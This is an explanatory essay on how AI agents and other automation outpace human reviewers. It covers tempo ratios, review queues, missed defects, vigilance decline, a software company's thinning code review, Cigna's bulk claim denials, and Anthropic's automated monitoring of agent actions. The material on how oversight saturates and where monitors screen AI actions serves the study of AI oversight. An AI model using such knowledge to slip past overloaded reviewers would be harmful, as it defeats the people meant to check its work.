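# When machines decide faster than people can review

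## What the mismatch is and how large it is

Tempo mismatch occurs when a machine produces decisions or work faster than the people responsible for them can judge them. It arises where people automate a task but keep the duty to supervise it. Examples include trading programs on stock exchanges, air-defence computers and, more recently, AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans a task, acts on it with software tools, looks at the result and carries on. Lawmakers and companies usually respond to the risks of such machines by requiring a person to oversee them, which assumes that the person has time to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act mandates effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and that makers of AI products tell users to review claims and double-check for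 mistakes.

A machine can get ahead of its reviewers in three ways. It may work fast, as a trading program does when it responds to a price change before any trader has seen it. Many copies may run at once, each no faster than a person. Or a single output may be very long. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, a news item on a Chinese language model, gives the model's limit for one reply as 384,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write) and its speed as 78.1 tokens a second. By the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token, the model could write 288,000 words in 82 minutes, and a person would need about 20 hours to read them.

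### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the supervisor's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise the action; and in machine learning, to provide corrections that become training data.

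In the sense that comes from weapons, a person is in the loop when they must approve each action before it happens, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the customer presses "confirm". A person is on the loop when the machine acts by default while they watch and can stop it, like a driver using cruise control. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene before the action is complete. Airbags work this way, and few people would want them to wait for approval.

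These positions depend on speed as much as on buttons. The driver with cruise control is on the loop so long as trouble takes several seconds to develop. If the car brakes hard for no reason with a lorry two metres behind, the same driver is out of the loop, though the brake and accelerator still work perfectly well. (Researchers on automation also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is still at the desk but has lost track of what the system is doing.)

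People fear two outcomes when the supervisor cannot keep up. One is rubber-stamping, where the supervisor approves decisions without exercising judgment. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users of AI agents approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, a state known as "approval fatigue". The other is delegation, where the supervisor openly gives the machine the authority to decide, with or without limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the shop lost money. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*,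 a version of the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Everybody knew the vending machine was making the decisions, and Anthropic could cap the loss in advance by keeping the shop small. When people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, the machine decides just as much, but the record shows a person's approval, so nobody has a reason to set a cap. Rubber-stamping therefore seems worse, at least where the stakes are modest. Where they are high, setting a limit on the machine is also difficult, because the limit has to be right before anyone has seen the machine act.

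### Wiener's statement of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described much of this problem early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which argued against the belief that a machine can give out only what its makers put in and that people can therefore correct it at any time. Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to act, conceivably years longer, and by then criticism is no longer relevant. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit a wall. This can happen even when the machine is no cleverer than its owner, if it is faster and more precise over a limited range of work.

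Wiener thought quick reflexes would not be enough, because control also needs information. People act by feedback, which means they do something, see the result and adjust. He compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. An off switch is of little use to a supervisor who does not know when to press it. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is set to maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner is ruined by the detection lag, the time between a machine's action and the moment a responsible person learns of it, even though no great speed is involved.

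Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance. He also thought that when an action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can step in, the people who start it should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. This is a severe condition, since all the checking has to happen before the action starts. He worried especially about learning machines trained on war games for "push-button war", which might win on points by sacrificing national survival.

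His evidence was slim: mainly draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, plus analogies and folk tales. He also held that trouble arises whenever two controllers that work together operate on very different timescales, whichever is faster, but he offered no way to tell how large a difference causes harm.

### The tempo ratio

A rough measure is the tempo ratio: the machine's output per hour divided by the amount its reviewers can properly judge per hour. The second quantity comes from their review capacity, the number of items a group of reviewers can judge in a given time at a stated depth. For written work the ratio is

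tempo ratio = (N × s × L) ÷ (m × v)

where N is the number of copies running, s the number of items each copy finishes in an hour, L the length of an item in words, m the number of reviewers and v the number of words each reviewer can judge in an hour. Speed, copies and length multiply one another on the top line. Below 1, the reviewers can keep up on average. At 5, they must leave four-fifths of the work unjudged or judge it less deeply than they meant to.

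The simplest comparison is between one model and one reviewer, and it treats reading as if it were judging. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At 0.75 words a token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 4,500 words a minute, about 19 times that reading speed. Measured model speeds are fairly close to 100 tokens a second. The table takes them from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* of October 2026 and converts them to words at the same rate.

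| Model and setting | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 4,365 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 3,735 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 3,555 | 15 |
| Celeris-1 (the fastest listed) | 1,663 | 74,835 | 314 |

These figures overstate the machine's speed because they leave out the wait before the answer begins. Artificial Analysis records 644 seconds before the first token from Claude Opus 5.5 at its "max" setting and 649 seconds in total, which at 97 tokens a second implies an answer of about 500 tokens. The model therefore takes almost eleven minutes to deliver about 375 words, which a person can read in a minute and a half. So a single model giving a short answer at this setting delivers text at about one-seventh of reading speed, and the reviewer has to wait for it. This ratio rises if the reviewer also has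 to follow the reasoning behind the answer.

The number of agents contributes far more to the mismatch than the speed of each one. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures on its own use of AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that its monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those decisions were spread evenly, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, and one attentive person could probably follow one agent. The platform as a whole made about 370 decisions a second. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would take 2.8 million hours for the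 month, which is full-time work for some 17,000 people.

Anthropic instead uses an automated monitor to screen every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocks about one decision in 47,000, and a separate automated review passes about 50 cases a week to people. These figures are Anthropic's own. Neither news report explains what counts as a decision, and many may be as small as opening a file, so the figure of 17,000 reviewers illustrates scale and should not be read as a staffing plan.

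The ratio can also rise while the number of engineers stays the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. That does not reduce the work of review, since padded code takes at least as long to read as good code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that organisations should expect when agents work together.

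### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 18, or of 18,000, does not by itself show that anyone has lost control, because much output needs no reading. Few people look through everything their spam filter discards, and heads of firms with thousands of employees have always had ratios far above 1, which they manage by sampling, auditing and trusting people. Some work can also be checked automatically. Reid and colleagues note that a program can verify much of what an agent produces in software engineering, and that errors there surface quickly, whereas legal work requires a qualified practitioner's assessment. The numerator should therefore count only the work that needs a person's judgment. How much that is depends on the task and on how serious an undetected error would be.

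Judging a text takes longer than reading it, which raises the ratio. Some old reading tests reviewed by Brysbaert resemble a checking task, because students had to find a word that spoiled the sense of each paragraph. On one test with very easy paragraphs, undergraduates read about 309 words a minute. On the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, which used harder, college-level text, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.5 rises from 18 to about 34. The comparison between the tests is loose because they also differed in length, but a planted wrong word is much easier to find than a flaw in an argument or a program.

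People cannot close this gap by reading faster. Brysbaert cites work by Rayner and colleagues showing that people cannot read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed they would be four times slower than the model. Someone reviewing an agent must also follow more than the text it produces. Mitchell and colleagues list its reasoning traces, choice of tools, inputs to those tools and changes of plan, much of it spread across components that can change or disappear. Review capacity is cut further by the vigilance decrement, which means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they spend on a task.

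The ratio also doesn't measure whether anyone can undo the action. An agent that drafts a thousand letters and leaves them in a folder does no harm, however far it gets ahead of the person reading them, but one that sends a single wrong payment may do a good deal of harm even at a ratio below 1. Wiener's condition was that the action is both fast and irrevocable. A second measure is therefore needed, which compares the time between the start of an action and the point after which nobody can reverse it with the time a person needs to notice and respond.

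### From microseconds to days

The time available for human review varies enormously between the fields where the mismatch has caused trouble. At 238 words a minute, a person takes about a quarter of a second to read one word. Trading programs act in microseconds, so a program can finish thousands of steps in that time. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. People can't review individual trades made in microseconds, so they can only set rules beforehand or halt the market afterwards.

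In air defence, operators have only seconds to decide. In ten seconds, an operator can read about 40 words, which is enough for a warning and a recommendation but not for the evidence behind them. By some accounts, soldiers have approved targets for attack at a similar pace. A person can formally be in the loop at this speed, but it is harder to say how much judgment they can exercise.

For AI agents, the relevant time span is minutes to days. A single step is often slow enough for a person to read, and harm may take many steps, or many agents, to build up. This leaves more time for human review than there is in markets or missile defence. A reviewer has enough time to check any one agent, but runs out because they have so many other items to review.

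## How a growing queue cuts the time spent on each check

Reviewers with a tempo ratio just below 1 keep up on average, but items may still wait days for review. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. It models items as arriving, waiting for a free reviewer and leaving once judged.

The arrival rate λ is the number of items that come in per hour, and the service rate μ is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour. With c reviewers, the utilisation is

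ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ)

which is the share of their time that the reviewers spend working. If every item needs a person's judgment, utilisation is the tempo ratio under another name.

Little's law connects the length of the queue to the wait. The average number of items in hand, Q, equals the arrival rate multiplied by W, the average time from an item's arrival to the decision on it:

Q = λ × W

The law holds for almost any queue whose average length becomes stable, even if requests arrive irregularly. If a team receives 20 requests a day and has 60 open on an average day, it can calculate that a request stays open for three days on average, without timing any of them.

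### Why waits explode before reviewers are fully busy

Predicting the wait from the rates alone takes more assumptions. In the simplest case there is one reviewer, items arrive at random moments, and the length of a check varies at random too (it follows an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones). Then

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Take a reviewer who can finish six items an hour, at ten minutes each.

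| Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Average time from arrival to decision | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |
| 5.94 | 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes | 99 |

From the top row to the bottom, arrivals not quite double, but the wait grows fifty-fold. This happens because items arrive in clumps, and a reviewer can't save the idle hours of a quiet Tuesday morning for the fifteen items that arrive on Wednesday. The reviewer can clear a clump only with spare capacity, which is μ − λ. At three arrivals an hour, spare capacity is three items an hour, so ten extra items take a little over three hours to clear. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, spare capacity is only 0.3 items an hour, so the same ten items take about 33 hours, and another clump will probably arrive before then.

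When λ reaches μ, the formula divides by zero and the queue no longer has a steady state. Above that point, the backlog grows by λ − μ items an hour for as long as the rates last. At seven arrivals an hour, the same reviewer would be 40 items behind after a 40-hour week and about 2,000 behind after a year. Several reviewers who share one queue have shorter waits at the same utilisation, because someone is more likely to be free when items arrive in a clump. But their queue also has a steady state only if λ stays below c × μ, where c is the number of reviewers.

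Real items also depend on one another, which makes things worse because an approved item is of no use while the item it depends on is still in the queue. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, the Google engineer Lee Boonstra (2026) describes a team that tried to split a huge AI-assisted change into smaller pieces for review. The first piece could not go in without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the team could not test anything as a whole. This is one team's story, on the blog of a company that sells AI tools, but the mechanism is plausible.

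### Ways out of an overloaded queue

Reviewers can keep up only if

arrivals × share that people check × minutes per check ≤ reviewers × minutes each one works

where all the quantities refer to the same period. A manager whose queue breaks this condition can hire reviewers, refuse some of the arrivals, let some items through unchecked, give some to a machine checker or allow each check to get shorter. If the manager does none of these things, the backlog grows.

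A backlog delays work and can also make it unusable. In *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 essay, the programmer Armin Ronacher points to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project with more than 2,500 open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that somebody normally reviews before they go in. Ronacher writes that in overloaded projects, many requests eventually become too out of date to merge, and the people who proposed them may have lost interest.

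Hiring helps for a time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets out a similar inequality and asks what happens when the load of review grows at a compound rate. If the load grows by a fraction g each year, and capacity starts at s times the load and stays fixed, the load overtakes capacity after

t* = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. Capacity appears only inside a logarithm. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent cut of 95% in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth works much better: halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito also lets capacity grow in a straight line, and the overload still comes. It need not come if capacity compounds faster than the load, which might happen if software for reviewers improved quickly enough. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis,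 so the 2.6 years illustrates the arithmetic and is no forecast.

Some institutions have begun to refuse work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, reports that they ended the bounty in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the aim was to receive fewer poor reports and spend less work validating them. In February curl, still without a bounty, moved its reports back to HackerOne, a platform for handling them, partly because the maintainers wanted to track the quality of reports and ban abusers. The software project Pi, which Ronacher describes, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust. In 2026 the preprint server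 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month, as Naito notes.

Refusing some submissions protects the checks on the rest, because maintainers still have time to read what they let in. But a limit of this kind turns away good submissions along with bad ones, and Pi's rule is hardest on newcomers. Reviewers must also be free to refuse, and patent offices are much less free to do so than software projects. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. According to Naito, the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. A company that pays for AI agents to write more code is also unlikely to refuse the extra code, because it asked for it.

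Machine checks are the obvious alternative for such a company. Boonstra's team now lets a reviewer approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which saves colleagues in other time zones a 12-hour wait. But each reviewer can also shorten their own checks without a budget or an announcement, and the record of approvals looks the same as before. Boonstra saw developers start to click "Approve" by reflex when they faced a stream of tiny approvals.

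Hurrying may be right, up to a point. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) reviews the mathematics of how fast a worker should go when both waiting and hurrying have downsides. In the standard models, the best speed stays the same or rises as the queue gets longer, because working faster saves more waiting when more people are in line. Reviewers need to know how many more defects they would miss by spending a minute less on a check.

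### What a shorter check catches

A small model gives a rough answer. Suppose that a reviewer who is looking at a defective item has the same chance of noticing the defect in every minute, at a rate of k per minute. Each further minute then shrinks the chance that the defect is still hidden by the same factor. After t minutes that chance is exp(−kt), and the reviewer has found the defect with probability 1 − exp(−kt). Now let N items arrive, let a share p of them contain one defect each, and let the reviewer divide a total of T minutes equally among them. Each item gets T ÷ N minutes, and the expected number of defects found is

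F = pN × (1 − exp(−kT ÷ N))

F can never exceed pkT, because 1 − exp(−x) is never larger than x. This limit does not depend on N, so a fixed amount of reviewing time yields at most a fixed number of finds, however many items arrive.

Suppose one item in 20 is defective (p = 0.05), the reviewer needs ten minutes on average to notice a defect (k = 0.1), and T is 2,400 minutes, or one 40-hour week. The ceiling is then 12 finds.

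| Items | Minutes per item | Defects present | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 86% |
| 240 | 10 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 63% |
| 600 | 4 | 30 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 2 | 60 | 10.9 | 49.1 | 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.2 | 600 | 11.9 | 588.1 | 2% |

When the number of items grows from 120 to 1,200, reviewers catch twice as many defects but miss 60 times as many. A manager who counts only the defects caught will see an improvement. Naito makes the related point that institutions in general respond to the errors they detect, while the number they miss rises with volume.

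In the model, reviewing a few items thoroughly finds fewer defects than skimming all of them. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes each on 120 of the 1,200 items and approves the other 1,080 unread finds 5.2 defects, compared with 10.9 from skimming everything. Skimming finds more because the first minute on a new item is always more likely to reveal a defect than the twenty-first minute on an item already reviewed.

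That holds only if reviewers can start finding defects immediately, but they usually have to work out what the item is for first. If this takes two minutes, 1,200 two-minute checks find no defects, even though a person has looked at every item. Giving 300 items eight minutes each is now close to the best plan. It finds 6.8 of the 60 defects and leaves 900 items unread. So below some minimum length of check, an approval gives no information about whether the item has defects. Reviewers with less time than that per item would do better to skip most of the queue and report that they did.

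These numbers are invented to show the shape of the relationship. In practice, some defects are harder to find than others, and people find the easy ones early, so the last minutes of a long check probably turn up fewer defects than in the model. The rate k also falls as a reviewer tires over a session.

### Code inspectors and hospital staff

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers record their own work in detail and review it themselves. The speed of review affected what share of the defects they removed, even after the analysis allowed for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

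If reviewing 200 lines an hour finds half the defects, the model gives 29% at 400 lines an hour and 16% at 800. Other data also suggest that faster reviewers find fewer defects, though they don't test those figures. According to the programmer Mike Conley's summary of a study of code reviews, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. An article on the trade site CMCrossroads, probably about the same study, advises reviewers to stay under 500 lines an hour and review at most 400 lines at once.

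Conley also reports that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour, though the rate dropped after about an hour. This bothered him because he expected the rate to depend on the reviewer's experience and the quality of the code. In the model, the yield per hour is indeed nearly constant when checks are short, at about pk finds a minute. But a constant hourly rate would make the 87% figure weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers who find the same number of defects every hour will find fewer per line when they cover more lines. People also go faster through clean code, which has fewer defects. The studies support the general direction of the model but don't test its exact curve.

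Hospitals provide better evidence that people speed up under load. Kc and Terwiesch used the records of a large American teaching hospital to study about 17,000 trips by porters who move patients around the building, and 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients admitted between 2003 and 2006. When the porters' load was 20% higher, a trip took about 3% less time, or roughly half a minute. In the surgery unit, patients went home sooner when more of the beds were full. A 10% higher load shortened the stay by more than two days in one statistical model and by 0.7 days in another, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

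Staff did not keep up the faster pace. Porters slowed down after four hours of unusually heavy demand, and a surgery unit that had run 1% above its normal load for a week kept patients about six hours longer. Overwork of 10% was also associated with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in the hospital death rate, which averaged 6.8%. The load at the time had no significant effect of its own on deaths. Early discharge had a significant but tiny effect, adding less than one death per 1,000 cases.

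*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of occupancy across a group of hospitals, also found a point beyond which staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and patients' stays grew longer again. This is a problem for anyone who plans a review queue with a fixed service rate μ, because overload first raises the rate, with some loss of care, and later lowers it when the backlog is worst.

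Patent examiners are closer to the reviewers of AI output than the porters are, since porters move patients rather than judge work, and the hospital kept no record of the porters' mistakes. Naito cites research on examiners who got fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

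### A company where the writing outran the reviewing

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed record of such a queue under AI output. It covers a company with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of requests carried the company's label for work by AI.

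The developers took up the tools in different months, and He and colleagues made use of this. They compared each developer's output after adoption with the same person's output before it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its stricter form the equation is

log(requests) = developer effect + month effect + β × (uses AI) + error

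where β measures what adoption adds. The developer effect removes lasting differences between people, and the month effect removes anything that touched everybody at once, such as a holiday. The estimates rest on the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never used the tools according to the usage logs. For β to be the effect of AI, the adopters' output would have had to move in parallel with their colleagues' if they had not adopted. Their output was flat beforehand, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

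Output per active developer rose from 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Adoption itself added about 12%, and the gain grew with use to about 1.46 times, on the researchers' main estimate. Two other methods gave smaller average effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

This design applies to writing code. For reviewing, He and colleagues had only a single company-wide series, with no comparison group. Those figures show what happened while AI output grew, but they can't rule out other causes in the same months.

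| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The top two rows are indexed to 100 in early 2025. For every 100 requests at that time, people commented on about 39, approved 50 without comment, and did not review 11. Of the 310 requests that replaced them, people commented on about 65, approved 145 without comment, and did not review 99. Requests with no human review thus grew ninefold, while commented reviews grew only a little faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual records. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while silent approvals by that reviewer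 roughly doubled. It looks very much as if people had a fixed amount of careful reviewing to give and handled the remaining requests by simply approving them. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At the old inspection standard, Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour, reviewing one developer's monthly output would have taken 26 hours in early 2025 and 63 hours in April 2026. The company probably never inspected at that depth, and some changed lines need little attention, but 63 hours is well over a third of a working month.

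The queue behaved much as the theory predicts. The time within which nine in ten merged requests went from first draft to merging rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests that got a commented human review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its speed by sending work around the slow queue, and late in the period it introduced AI review with automatic approval.

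Review thinned for all code, not only AI code, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time. Among requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without it. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, neither distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human reviewers' comments had been catching many obvious faults and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have risen. The AI reviewers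 may have caught those faults, or the human comments may have mostly concerned other things.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. A defect that triggers no warning and passes the usual tests doesn't raise the revert rate, and neither does code that works but that nobody can later maintain. The share of AI-written code rose fastest after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so faults that take longer to appear had only a few months to show up. He and colleagues add that the changes labelled as AI-written may be safer ones. They also found that bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. Without the company's bug records, they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

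The company is a favourable case, with generous budgets and many new code repositories, so He and colleagues treat its gain in output as an upper bound for the industry.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors' review of some claims had almost disappeared before language models were involved. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system called PXDX, which Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 claims took ten seconds. According to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports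 that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

The 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, too few to learn what a claim is for, so on any reasonable assumption the doctors could not have caught the software's errors. The company lost nothing by this if the software's decisions were sound. According to Becker's, many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files. A doctor's approval on each denial at least looked like compliance, which Cigna would have given up by saying openly that the software decided. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the designers feared a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved the idea.

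Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This doesn't address the denials, which were the subject of the complaint. The published figures show how short a check can become when only the signature matters, but they don't show that a growing queue shortened the checks over time, because PXDX allowed bulk rejection by design.

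Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued Cigna in a federal court in California. They argued that state rules demand a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. On 30 October 2026, more than three years after the first report, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

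## Why people watching automation stop noticing failures

Reviewers with plenty of time still miss failures, especially when failures are rare. Psychologists began to study this because of British aircrews in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on the attention of tank crews, recounts that these observers were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, yet missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

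### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, reduced the radar screen to a single six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step a second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report the jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 jumps per half-hour, or one in 150 movements, while Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives it as 12 in 20 minutes, or one in 100. People usually watched for two hours.

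Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end. In later studies with many other tasks, accuracy stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

Mackworth also found that people who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again recovered fully. Having to listen for a telephone call while watching made people worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message to try harder. In a third variation, Mackworth told people that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this had no effect.

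The decline in detection over time may be smaller than in Mackworth's clock test. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially over by 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He had to relax his original standards for the studies because none met them.

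### Seeing less, or reporting less

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be worse at telling them apart from harmless items, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations. It assumes each item gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Real signals give more evidence on average than harmless items, but the ranges overlap. The watcher reports an item when its evidence passes a threshold called the criterion.

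Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. If H is the share of signals that the watcher reports and F the share of harmless items reported by mistake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (84% becomes about +1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% about −1). Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective.

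| Reviewer | d′ | c | Defects reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 17 of 20 (84%) | 155 of 980 (16%) |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 14 of 20 (69%) | 65 of 980 (7%) |
| Later, with less sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 14 of 20 (69%) | 302 of 980 (31%) |

Both later reviewers catch 14 defects, so a manager who counts only catches can't tell them apart. The reviewer who has become stricter about flagging items still distinguishes good items from bad as well as before. That reviewer now misses three more defects but raises 90 fewer false alarms, which may be a sensible trade. A change in what the reviewer expects, or in the penalty for a miss, could reverse this shift. The less sensitive reviewer needs rest or a clearer display.

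Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens since they first applied the theory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute through 75 years of experiments. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss. By 1979, Raja Parasuraman had an explanation for the conflict. Sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. It did not fall when the item itself contained everything needed for the judgment, as when the watcher listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. The criterion grew stricter in both kinds of task.

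See and colleagues (1995) challenged that division. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. Pace still mattered in some tasks. The predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest pace to 1.0 at the fastest when people compared physical features with a remembered standard, and to 0.5 when they judged symbols without needing to remember a standard.

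Part of this loss of sensitivity may come from the way researchers calculate it. Most watchers make hardly any false alarms, and a rate close to zero can't fall much further. If such a watcher becomes stricter, hits fall while false alarms stay where they are, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never took place. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, naming animals without four legs, that people might pick by mistake. When the researchers compared the targets with only these lures, people still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Lapses of attention cause a similar problem, because someone who is daydreaming reports nothing.

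Klein and Feltmate accept both problems but think it is unjustified to claim that sensitivity never falls. The newest work mostly attributes the vigilance decrement to shifts in criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, and a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues reports changes in bias, lapses and guesses, but not in sensitivity. So a stricter criterion is well established across tasks, and a loss of sensitivity is most plausible in fast tasks that place demands on memory.

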